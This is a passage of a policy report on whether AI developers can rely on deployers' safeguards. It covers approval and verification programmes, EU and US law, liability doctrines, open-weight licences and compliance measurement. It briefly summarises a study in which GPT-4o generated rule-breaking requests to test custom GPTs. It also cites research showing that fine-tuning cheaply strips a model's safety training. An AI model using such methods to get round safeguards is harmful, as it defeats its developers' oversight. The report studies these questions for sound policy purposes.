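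There is some evidence that OpenAI's early requirements targeted the wrong problems. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it hadn't predicted or hadn't expected to be so common. Examples included racist role-play and spam for dubious medical products. OpenAI had limited output length to make disinformation harder to write, but a pilot study found that this had little effect on policy violations. It learned these things by watching how people used the model, so it had good reason to put more effort into monitoring.

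When OpenAI ended the review, though, it also gave up its routine chance to ask deployers about safeguards that monitoring can't detect, such as a clinician reading drafts.

Customers had mixed feelings. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a forum thread from October 2022, one developer recalled long delays under the old system, which suggests that reviews often missed the two-day target. Another was wary of spending months on a product and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. Honest deployers could no longer use the approval process to find out early what a vague rule meant, and had to work it out themselves.

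OpenAI could enforce its safeguard requirements by cutting off a developer's access, as it did with Jason Rohrer. He ran Project December, a website where people chatted with GPT-3 characters or designed their own, and one man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead*, the dispute began when Rohrer asked OpenAI for a larger usage quota. OpenAI told him to filter sensitive topics, monitor conversations for toxic language and stop users from designing their own chatbots. NDTV reported that he refused to add the monitoring tool, and OpenAI ended his access in September 2021.

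The site had already been public for months, so OpenAI's leverage came more from the quota than from any check before launch. A developer today could likewise ask a deployer for evidence of its safeguards when the deployer asks for a larger quota. But OpenAI knew that Rohrer hadn't met its conditions because he told them. It would be much harder to detect that a clinic had agreed to staff a queue and later stopped.

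### Microsoft's Limited Access programme

In June 2022, Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply before they could use its facial recognition services, and gave existing customers a year to get approval. Software that only detects a face in a picture remained available to everyone. Microsoft also ended general access to features meant to infer emotion, gender or age from a face, so it no longer had to trust customers' promises about those features.

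Under its terms for the Face service, Microsoft accepts only "managed" customers, meaning those that work directly with one of its account teams. They must choose a use from Microsoft's list and may have to verify their details again periodically. US police departments can't use the service, and nobody else can use it for them. According to a July 2025 copy of its general rules, Microsoft aims to answer applications within 5 to 10 business days and rejects any sent from a personal email address.

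Microsoft once took the same approach to OpenAI's models on its cloud. In July 2024, *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* confined each customer to the uses it had selected on a registration form, and adding a use required another form. By November, *Limited access for Azure OpenAI Service* allowed, without registration, every use that complied with the product terms and code of conduct. A safety argument that relied on Microsoft's registration of uses in mid-2024 would have been out of date within months.

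Under the current rules in Microsoft's *Limited access*, customers must register to use a few designated models. They also need approval to change abuse monitoring or to turn off some or all of the content filters. Only managed customers and members of certain programmes can get that approval. Any customer may still adjust how severe content must be before the filters block it.

Under this narrower check, the filters stay on unless Microsoft agrees to turn them off, so its records should show which customers lack them. A safety argument could then assume that all other customers have the filters, but not that they use the default setting, which customers can loosen without asking. The clinic's human review has no similar check. Microsoft doesn't need to approve the chatbot, and Anthropic's usage policy also lets a deployer start making high-risk recommendations without prior approval.

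### Verified access for cybersecurity and biology

The same request to exploit a software flaw can come from a burglar or from a company testing its own locks, so the developer needs to know who is asking. In Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, an announcement about restricted access to its Mythos models, the company admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built robust enough safeguards against misuse of such a model's hacking abilities. It planned to give more organisations access for specific defensive tasks through its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers:

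| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity, a description of their security work, and attested login security | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test defences by attacking them | Also evidence of such work, for example an accreditation or a redacted test report, and more attested controls | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but now longer because of high demand |
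| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test those systems, and a list of work they can't do with Red Team Access | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each one with the US government |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually won't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. A registry entry would be much harder for an impostor to produce than a description of security work. Even so, for attested controls such as background checks, Anthropic has only the deployer's promise.

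An approved customer gets a limited exemption from Anthropic's safeguards. The firm Fintable received one by email in September, under an earlier version of the scheme. The email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), unblocked basic penetration testing for one organisation ID and only for the uses described in the application. Requests for ransomware development stayed blocked. Anthropic kept the right to monitor the account and to narrow or revoke the exemption. In December it added blocks on new ways to break widely used cryptography, and its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* applies them to approved members too.

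Approval depends on monitoring, so members must normally let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic's April 2026 application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose data Anthropic didn't retain. Some organisations with an exemption from retention can now join for internal use. A clinic might reasonably object on privacy grounds to a similar condition.

By default, approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug-hunting. A firm that wants to serve customers needs a separate approval for each service, which is the closest current equivalent to the clinic's case. In a "managed service", the firm's staff use the model on a customer's behalf, and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The firm must explain how the service runs and who operates the model, and a named company officer must sign off. Anthropic makes human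 review a condition of access and asks about it in advance, but the evidence it lists doesn't include a test of how many errors the reviewers catch.

Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, because it can't rely on the deployer to keep control.

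An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic might refuse an organisation if its main business is not defensive, if Anthropic cannot confirm what it does, or if a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI planned to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Individuals verify their identity online, while companies apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 refuse vetted defenders less often but still restricted requests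 that could enable real-world harm.

Both companies run similar schemes for biology. Anthropic's usage policy lists a Life Sciences Verification Program with its own eligibility criteria, and approval for cyber work doesn't loosen the safeguards on biology. Applicants under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* need a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls.

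Neither company appears to have published how many organisations have applied to these programmes or how many it has refused. The figures Axios reported were a target. Without counts of approvals and later removals, an outside reviewer can't judge how selective the programmes are or how often approved members misuse their access.

### Exceptions and resellers

OpenAI still approves some uses case by case. Under its November 2026 policy, it may allow a specific partner an otherwise prohibited use after reviewing the partner, the use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. The permission covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. National security, intelligence and law enforcement uses need such approval.

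This is similar to the old app review but covers a different group. OpenAI examines the safeguards of deployers that want an exception to a general rule and trusts the others to follow it. A clinic whose doctors approve every dose doesn't ask for an exception, so OpenAI doesn't review its safeguards.

Since 20 November 2026, "model-access intermediaries", businesses that let third parties use OpenAI's models directly, have also needed prior review and approval. OpenAI's October 2025 policy had no such rule. The rule matters because an intermediary can stand between OpenAI and thousands of deployers. OpenAI could require intermediaries to identify their customers, pass on the usage policy and cut off customers who break it.

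The policy doesn't list what OpenAI checks, and the rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works. Some intermediaries may not face a new review because OpenAI's existing agreements still apply. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale.

A company that sells a blood-pressure chatbot to fifty clinics probably doesn't count as an intermediary, because OpenAI exempts businesses that merely build its models into an application, and the clinics reach the model only through the chatbot. OpenAI could therefore approve every reseller carefully and still not know about the clinics.

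### What approval costs

Delaying access harms safety as well as business. A defender who waits two weeks for Red Team Access may leave a flaw unpatched, and a clinic that waits may keep missing side effects that the chatbot would have caught.

Providers can also turn down small firms for reasons unrelated to their safeguards. Andy Bell's startup needed to process sensitive material that Microsoft's filters kept blocking, so it applied to have the filters modified. Bell (2026) reports in *Azure OpenAI API* that Microsoft refused, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and told him it wasn't accepting applications to become a managed customer. This is one firm's account, but the refusal matches Microsoft's published rules. Managed customers have an account manager, which may help Microsoft know them but is poor evidence that their safeguards work.

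Anthropic lets small testing firms without an accreditation or similar proof qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and a redacted document from recent work. A developer that approved medical chatbots could likewise accept results from tests with deliberately planted errors from a clinic too small to have a compliance department.

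Staff time is probably the largest obstacle to reviewing every application. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each could get through 300 in about four weeks. One million would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 people working full-time for a year, and half an hour isn't enough to test a medical product properly. If only 2% of the million needed approval and each review took four hours, about 47 people could do the work in a year. A developer would need to define that 2% clearly, and some deployers would describe their products differently to avoid being included.

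Approvals also go out of date. Suppose 92% of approved clinics staff their review queue at first, and a tenth of those still staffing it stop each year. After three years only 67% are staffing it, below the 70% among all the clinics that applied. Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, changed even faster, when its vendor added a feature that the charity hadn't approved. An approval should therefore name the product version and expire after a set time or a major change. Microsoft reserves the right to ask for details again and Anthropic can review access at any time, but neither right guarantees regular checks.

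### When approval earns more credit than a policy clause

Approval adds the most protection when it controls who is exempt from the developer's own safeguard. Someone who wants help with an attack can ignore a usage policy, but if Anthropic's cyber blocks apply to all unapproved customers, he has to defeat them, fool the identity check or steal an approved account. The login rules in Anthropic's programme make theft harder. A safety argument can include the blocks' measured effectiveness for unapproved customers. For approved accounts, it has to treat the lifted blocks as giving no protection and rely on vetting, monitoring and the remaining blocks.

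Use-case approval also deserves some credit for product features that a reviewer can test, such as an age setting, a limit on subjects or a filter that keeps working for an hour. That credit should last only until the product or model changes. A reviewer can check AI disclosure just as easily, but it supports only the separate claim about what users know.

Approving a clinic on the basis of a form gives the developer hardly more reason to rely on human review than the clause requiring that review does. The developer could rely more on the review if the clinic had to pass a seeded-error test before launch and at each renewal, and lost access if it failed or sent no results. None of the programmes described here does this for a medical chatbot.

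A developer who releases downloadable weights can check people before they download the model but can't revoke their access afterwards. In 2020, OpenAI gave this as a reason for offering an API instead. Approval of a download therefore shows who received the model and what they promised at the time, but the developer can't cut off a recipient who later drops a safeguard.

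## Deciding when the law supports relying on a deployer

A developer that can't inspect its deployers may still be able to cite a law that requires them to add a safeguard. Under such a law, a clinic that skips the review could be fined and lose its API account. Courts have also spent decades deciding when a supplier may rely on another company to protect people from its product, and anyone judging a safety argument can use the questions those courts ask.

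A legal duty supports the argument only if it is already in force, binds the right company and requires the safeguard the argument relies on. Several well-known AI laws fail at least one of these tests for the clinic's chatbot.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's "provider" is whoever offers it under their own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses it under its own authority (European Commission guidelines on AI transparency, 2026). If a software company sells the blood-pressure chatbot to fifty clinics, the company is the provider and each clinic is a deployer. A clinic that builds and uses its own chatbot is both provider and deployer.

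| Party | Term in the AI Act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trains the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 |
| Software company | Provider of an AI system | Make sure people know they are talking to AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Clinic | Deployer of a high-risk AI system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

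Article 53 requires the model's developer to give the software company information about the model, including its usage policy. If the developer doesn't, the software company can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). But Article 53 doesn't require the software company to tell the developer whether anyone reviews the doses. Klyman (2024) pointed out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that the Act also doesn't require developers to enforce their usage policies.

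Article 25 covers companies that turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. If a hospital sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended text of the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known failure modes and give access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

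If the original provider relies on that exemption, ruling out high-risk uses to avoid helping the hospital, it can't also claim that those uses are safe because hospitals review the output. It should treat any such use as a breach that no safeguard covers.

A developer that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the developer will give. The agreement is meant to help the provider comply, but the developer could use it to ask for something in return, such as the clinics' seeded-error results.

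### Human oversight

Article 26 comes closest to requiring the clinic's review. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep any system logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may pose a serious risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. New York City had no such duty when it left its business chatbot online for almost two years.

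But a deployer can oversee a system without checking every output. A clinic could assign a well-trained nurse to watch for problems and still let most dose suggestions reach patients unread. The Act does require deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, so the developer should get its review condition into the software company's instructions. A clinic that skipped the review would then break the law as well as a contract. The developer also needs a contract that gives it incident reports, because Article 26 requires deployers to send them to the system's provider and the authorities.

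None of this applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Software that suggests doses for individual patients is probably a medical device that needs outside assessment, which would put the clinic's chatbot in the later group. Medical-device law already applies to such software, so for now a developer should ask the software company for its medical-device certificate and the accompanying instructions.

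Many older systems will be exempt from the new rules. An Annex III system that is on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer could still be using an exempt CV-ranking tool in 2029. A developer whose safety argument relies on Article 26 therefore needs to know when each product went on sale.

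### Chatbot disclosure

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and national authorities handle most enforcement.

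The duty falls on the company that offers the chatbot under its own name. The Commission only encourages the maker of the underlying model to help, such as by building in ways to identify the system as AI. According to DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), the guidelines reject a notice in the terms and conditions, a vague reference to an "assistant", and a general banner saying that a website's services use AI. Products that give health guidance may also need periodic reminders. The guidelines aren't binding, but a developer can use their wording to write a checkable condition.

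The clinic's review could weaken the software company's duty to disclose. Article 50 covers AI that communicates with people directly rather than through a human intermediary. Because a clinician approves each dose suggestion before the patient sees it, the software company could argue that the article doesn't cover those suggestions. That argument would be harder to make for messages that go straight to the patient, such as questions about her readings.

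When the law clearly requires a deployer to tell users that they are dealing with AI, the developer has better grounds to assume the notice exists than if it relied only on its own usage policy. The law doesn't make the notice more effective, and in experiments a plain AI label did little to reduce most harms.

### Safeguards that model developers must supply themselves

Model developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

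The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to models rather than the systems that others build on them, although one of its principles is to assess risk in context. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists some of the Code's example safeguards: filtering training data, changing the model's behaviour, releasing the model in stages, and offering deployers tools to reduce systemic risk. A developer can easily document that it offers deployers a filter, but to count the filter as a working safeguard, it would also need to know how many of them switch it on, because the Code's signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work.

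When the harm is severe, a usage policy may do little to satisfy the law. From 2 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably and reproducibly make such material must have reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. Possible measures include usage restrictions, refusal training, filters and abuse detection, but they count as adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A usage restriction that nobody checks would probably not meet that standard.

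### State laws in the US

Congress was still considering chatbot bills in August 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) reviewed them. But by the end of July, 16 states had already passed chatbot laws that year, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. Most of the new laws deal with emotional harms such as dependence and self-harm, and ten have specific provisions for minors.

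California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could take it for a human. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is AI and to take a break. They must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York also requires three-hour reminders, but for users of any age.

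The clinic's chatbot is probably not a companion under either law. JCOTS argues that policymakers shouldn't separate companion chatbots from general ones that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same technology and design. A patient who confides in the blood-pressure chatbot every evening may be as attached to it as she would be to a companion chatbot, and there may be no law requiring a reminder.

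Another California law, AB 3030, fits the clinic better. Since January 2025, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message. A developer can therefore expect a law-abiding clinic in California to disclose AI or review its messages, but the law doesn't require both. Anthropic's usage policy requires both, so for dose advice the developer would be relying on its own terms for whichever safeguard the law didn't make the clinic use.

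Illinois is stricter about therapy. A 2025 law requires a licensed therapist to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates, and it prohibits AI from conducting therapy with clients. A developer could cite this law in a safety argument for a therapy product used in Illinois, but not for the same product used elsewhere.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act divided duties between developers and deployers, much as a safety argument that relies on deployers would. As passed, it required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to give deployers documentation. Deployers had to assess the system's impact, notify the people affected, and offer an appeal with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026, and during 2026 policymakers worked on narrower rules to replace it. Anyone counting a Colorado deployer's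 appeal process as a safeguard should therefore check the current statute first and date the citation.

### When a supplier may rely on someone in between

American courts developed the learned-intermediary doctrine for prescription drugs. A drug company normally has to warn users of a drug's dangers, but under this doctrine it can meet that duty by warning the doctor, who knows both the drug and the patient and without whom the patient can't get the drug. In the 1960s and 1970s, some courts refused to apply the doctrine to mass vaccination programmes because no doctor weighed the risks for each person.

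The sophisticated-intermediary doctrine extends the idea to other products, such as industrial chemicals sold to a manufacturer. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), Special Electric had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, a very large maker of asbestos products. William Webb had handled Johns-Manville's pipes and developed cancer. The California Supreme Court held that a supplier doesn't have to warn users itself if it "actually and reasonably" relies on the buyer to warn them, and has either warned the buyer or sold to one that already knows the specific danger. Special Electric lost because, although Johns-Manville was an expert buyer, Special Electric hadn't shown that it actually and reasonably relied on Johns-Manville to warn users.

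The cases suggest three questions for a developer that relies on a deployer:

- Did the deployer know about the specific danger?
- Could the developer reasonably expect the deployer to act on it?
- Could the developer have protected people directly?

A clinic knows that wrong doses hurt people, but it may not know that this model gets one suggestion in 200 wrong, or that it does worse when the prompt omits a drug. A usage policy that requires "meaningful" review conveys neither fact. The developer should send its test results to whoever runs the review.

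A developer has good reason to expect a clinic to review drafts, because its clinicians owe the patient a professional duty and could lose their licences, and the patient or her family can sue. But review takes staff time, and the developer can't reasonably keep relying on it after learning that many similar clinics skip it. A clinic that sends out unread drafts is much like a mass vaccination programme, in that nobody weighs the risk for the individual patient.

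The developer can't supply a clinician or see the patient's full record, so the clinic is better placed to catch an ordinary dosing error. But the developer could do more than write a rule, such as training the model to ask for missing information or refusing dose advice to customers that haven't passed a seeded-error test. The cheaper and more effective such a measure would be, the harder it is to defend relying on the clinic alone.

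Given these answers, the developer could defend relying on a clinic that has received the error rates and returned good test results, but would have a weak case for relying on an unknown customer that clicked "accept". OpenAI's case for relying on the maker of the Kumma teddy bear would have been weaker still, because OpenAI had already said that its safeguards could fail in long conversations and could have tested the toy itself.

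Lawyers can't yet say how far these doctrines protect AI developers. The doctrines concern warnings, so a supplier that warns a doctor properly can still be liable for a badly made drug. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), the lawyer Brenda Leong reads OpenAI's rule on licensed professionals as an attempt to shift as much responsibility as possible to users. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, doubts that anyone knows whether the rule will be enough.

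A developer that would win in court may still have an unsafe product. A judge decides who should pay after a patient takes the wrong dose, but a safety argument needs an estimate of how many patients will take one. If a third of clinics skip the review, it doesn't protect their patients, however reasonable the developer was to trust those clinics. The three questions are most useful for rejecting bad assumptions before anyone estimates how reliable the good ones are.

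### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective component, which could be a model, can be liable together with the maker of the finished product.

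A court judging whether a product is defective considers the product's instructions and foreseeable use. An instruction to have a clinician review every dose therefore helps the developer, but less so if the developer could foresee that many clinics would ignore it. If the court finds the model defective, the clinic's failure to review the dose doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer may recover part of the money from others. The developer also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

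The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product, for example if the software company's database dropped a drug from the prompt. To prove that, it would need records of what information the model required and what the software company agreed to supply. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it doesn't. So a developer with written conditions and test results is in a better position than one with only a usage policy.

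The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't help someone who loses a job or a loan because of a bad recommendation. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

### Usage terms on open weights

Developers of open-weight models usually put their usage rules in the licence. These rules are legally binding, unlike the "out-of-scope uses" in a model card, the document that describes a model, so a developer that mentions clinician review only in the model card hasn't required it. In 2024, Klyman examined the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models. Only eight of the 30 policies explicitly restricted medical advice.

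Enforcing a licence is much harder than enforcing API terms. Once a clinic has downloaded the weights, the developer can't cut it off by closing an account, and would have to discover the breach, show that the product runs its model, and sue, possibly abroad. The clinic may also have got a modified copy, under another name, from someone else. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled, which could weaken a claim against someone who never agreed to the licence.

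Deployers can also remove protections that the developer trained into the model. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) describe research in which further training cheaply undid a model's safety training, and even harmless training data accidentally weakened it. They expect governments will need to make the original developers reduce these risks, for example by restricting how others can modify the model.

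Klyman agrees that usage policies are hard to enforce, and found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce them, but he still thinks the policies significantly affect the market. Large companies are probably the main reason. A hospital's lawyers will read a licence before they approve a model, because a breach could come out in a lawsuit or an audit, whereas a two-person startup may never read it.

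Companies also find it easier to obey a ban than to add a safeguard. A hospital can comply with a ban on writing malware by doing nothing, but to comply with a review clause it must pay clinicians for hours of review that the licensor will never see. A developer might therefore give a licence some credit for keeping large companies away from prohibited uses, but should give it almost none for a costly safeguard unless deployers supply evidence that they have added it.

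Public law can be a better basis than the licence, because a regulator doesn't need the developer's permission or records to act. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk uses or chatbot disclosure. A company that offers a chatbot under its own name in the EU must tell people that it is AI, whether it rents the model through an API or runs downloaded weights on its own servers.

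## Measuring how many deployers implement the safeguards

A law or licence gives deployers a reason to add a safeguard, but the developer still has to find out how many have done so. For a safety argument, the developer needs to know the safeguard's coverage, which is the share of risky use that happens where the safeguard is in place. The developer can start by checking a sample of deployers, then weight each result by how much that deployer uses the model.

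### What each method can see

A developer can ask deployers which safeguards they use, hold test conversations with their products, scan app stores, study API traffic, inspect records or collect incident reports. Outsiders can use some of these methods too.

| Method | AI disclosure | Content moderation | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own statement | A claim | A claim | A claim |
| Test conversation | The notice a user sees | What gets through | An instant reply rules it out |
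| Scan of an app store | Notices in the listing | Banned purposes that the listing advertises | Almost nothing |
| API traffic | Instructions to identify as AI, but not the notice on screen | Harmful requests and replies, if the developer can read them | Hints from timing |
| Records | Past versions of the notice | Filter settings and logs | Review logs, rosters and seeded-error results |
| Incident reports | Complaints from people who felt misled | Harmful messages that someone noticed | Very little, since patients can't tell |

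Disclosure that AI is in use is the easiest safeguard to check from outside. A tester can open a clinic's chatbot, look for the notice and ask whether a person or an AI is replying. Disclosure is harder to check when the public doesn't interact with the AI directly, as when a bank uses it to decide on loans and sends refusals by letter. The tester would have to apply for a loan, and could tell that a notice was missing only if they already knew the bank used AI.

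A tester can partly check whether a deployer has added moderation by sending messages that the product ought to block, or by sending a companion app prewritten hints of suicidal thoughts to see whether it offers a crisis line. But when a product refuses, the tester can't tell whether the deployer's filter stopped the request or the model declined by itself, so passing the test may not show that the deployer added a safeguard.

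Human review is very hard to detect from outside, and the main evidence is response time. If a dose suggestion arrives three seconds after the patient's question, nobody reviewed it, but a ten-minute delay doesn't show that somebody did. The timing of API requests can provide similar evidence. If the model receives the patient's answer to a draft 20 seconds after writing it, a clinician had no time to review the draft properly.

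The developer needs records to get better evidence. Suppose the clinic's software labels each request for a dose suggestion, and the reseller counts 330 of them in a month. If the clinic's log contains only 250 decisions by clinicians, 80 drafts have no recorded decision. The reseller can count the requests without reading any patient's messages.

### Automated conversations with custom GPTs

Custom GPTs are chatbots that people set up inside ChatGPT by writing instructions, uploading files or connecting outside services. OpenAI reviews them before they appear in its GPT Store. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that tests how well custom GPTs follow OpenAI's rules.

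The program searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and collected each GPT's title and description. For each GPT, GPT-4o then wrote five requests that invited the GPT to break a particular rule. The program sent these through the ChatGPT website, and GPT-4o judged the answers against a more detailed version of the rule. A GPT failed if any of its five answers broke the rule.

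| Type of GPT | OpenAI's rule, in short | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic | No GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship | 98.0% |
| Academic | No academic dishonesty | About two thirds |
| Cybersecurity | No compromising other people's privacy | 7.4% |
| All 782 | | 58.7% |

These figures measure how often products broke bans, which is close to measuring compliance with a domain restriction. They don't show whether deployers added a safeguard that OpenAI required. The figure for romantic GPTs is high partly because searching for "girlfriend" finds GPTs that people made to break the rule.

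Rodriguez and colleagues also sent 688 of the sets of requests to plain GPT-4. The custom GPTs failed on 382 of these sets (56%) and GPT-4 failed on 362 (53%), so most of the failures would have happened without any customisation. The overall figure of 58.7% therefore mostly reflects the behaviour of OpenAI's own model rather than carelessness by deployers.

The failure rate also depends on how many requests the test includes. A product that breaks a rule in one answer out of ten has a 41% chance of failing a five-request test and a 65% chance of failing a ten-request test. The judge, GPT-4o, can also make mistakes. It agreed with a human annotator on 39 of 40 answers, but if it wrongly failed one good answer in 40, a fully compliant product would fail the five-request test 12% of the time. Only 7.4% of the cybersecurity GPTs failed, so false alarms were probably rarer than that, at least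 for that rule.

Some rules are too vague to test. Three human annotators agreed little more than they would have by chance about which answers broke the rules when the requests used role-play or storytelling, so the large test used only direct requests. A developer will have the same trouble measuring "meaningful" review if its staff can't agree on what counts as meaningful.

The test cost $10.06, or just over a cent per GPT. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that having a person spend five minutes on each would cost about $1.25 in wages per GPT. They sent their evidence to OpenAI, which replied five days later and asked them to report each GPT on a public form. They considered this unworkable for so many GPTs. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone. OpenAI could have found some of the others with its own search box. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) had already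 reported that searching for "girlfriend" brought up several chatbots of the kind OpenAI bans.

Custom GPTs should be among the easiest products for OpenAI to check for safeguards, because OpenAI hosts them and stores their instructions. It can see much less of the software that a clinic builds for itself on the API.

### A scan of medical GPTs

For *Do No Harm?* (2026), Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood searched the GPT Store for 171 medical terms in January 2026, found 6,233 medical GPTs and studied 1,500 of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions against OpenAI's policies, and the researchers classed 49.8% of the GPTs as non-compliant. People checked a fifth of the GPTs and agreed with the automated scoring about 90% of the time.

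The scan measures what the GPTs advertise. A name such as "Instant Diagnosis AI" suggests that a GPT gives advice OpenAI restricts, but doesn't show what the GPT tells a patient. The scan also can't show whether a professional is involved in the way OpenAI requires.

Ogundoyin and colleagues also looked for privacy policies, which are closer to a disclosure safeguard because anyone can check for them. Of the 170 GPTs that could exchange data with outside services, 73 (43%) had a privacy policy that the researchers could open. Many of the others named no outside service or had broken links. Of the 38 policies the researchers analysed, nearly 70% fell below the researchers' standard, often because they didn't explain how the service shares data. If the other accessible policies were similar, about 13% of the 170 GPTs had an adequate one. These policies cover the use of data, so this result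 doesn't measure how many products tell people they are talking to AI.

Among the 1,000 most used GPTs, the accuracy of medical answers had almost no correlation with the number of conversations or with good or bad reviews. A developer that waits for complaints is likely to miss wrong advice, since patients often can't recognise it.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. The notice requirement is similar to Anthropic's rule that people must know when AI contributed to a decision about them. But this is a city's rule for employers, so compliance with it is only a rough guide to how well deployers follow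 a usage policy.

In the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The 95% of employers with no audit report found may still have complied with the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it uses a tool in one of these ways.

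An employer without a published audit may therefore have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be breaking the law. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply with the law but not those that violate it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two others supplied audit reports that the students had missed.

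Anthropic's exclusions also make it hard to tell which deployers the review rule covers. If a tester finds no sign of review at a health chatbot, the company behind it can reply that the chatbot gives only general information, so the rule doesn't apply. To find out how many deployers the rule covers, the developer should first ask each deployer to declare whether its product suggests doses, and check some of the answers with test conversations.

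Published evidence can also give too favorable a picture. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, the level below which US regulators may suspect discrimination. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below it, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. A developer that let clinics choose whether to send in their seeded-error results would probably get similarly flattering results.

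Inspecting records works only if the inspector is thorough. The city's consumer agency checked the published audits of 32 companies and flagged one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. State auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. A developer could have a second inspector recheck some of the clinics' logs without seeing the first inspector's results.

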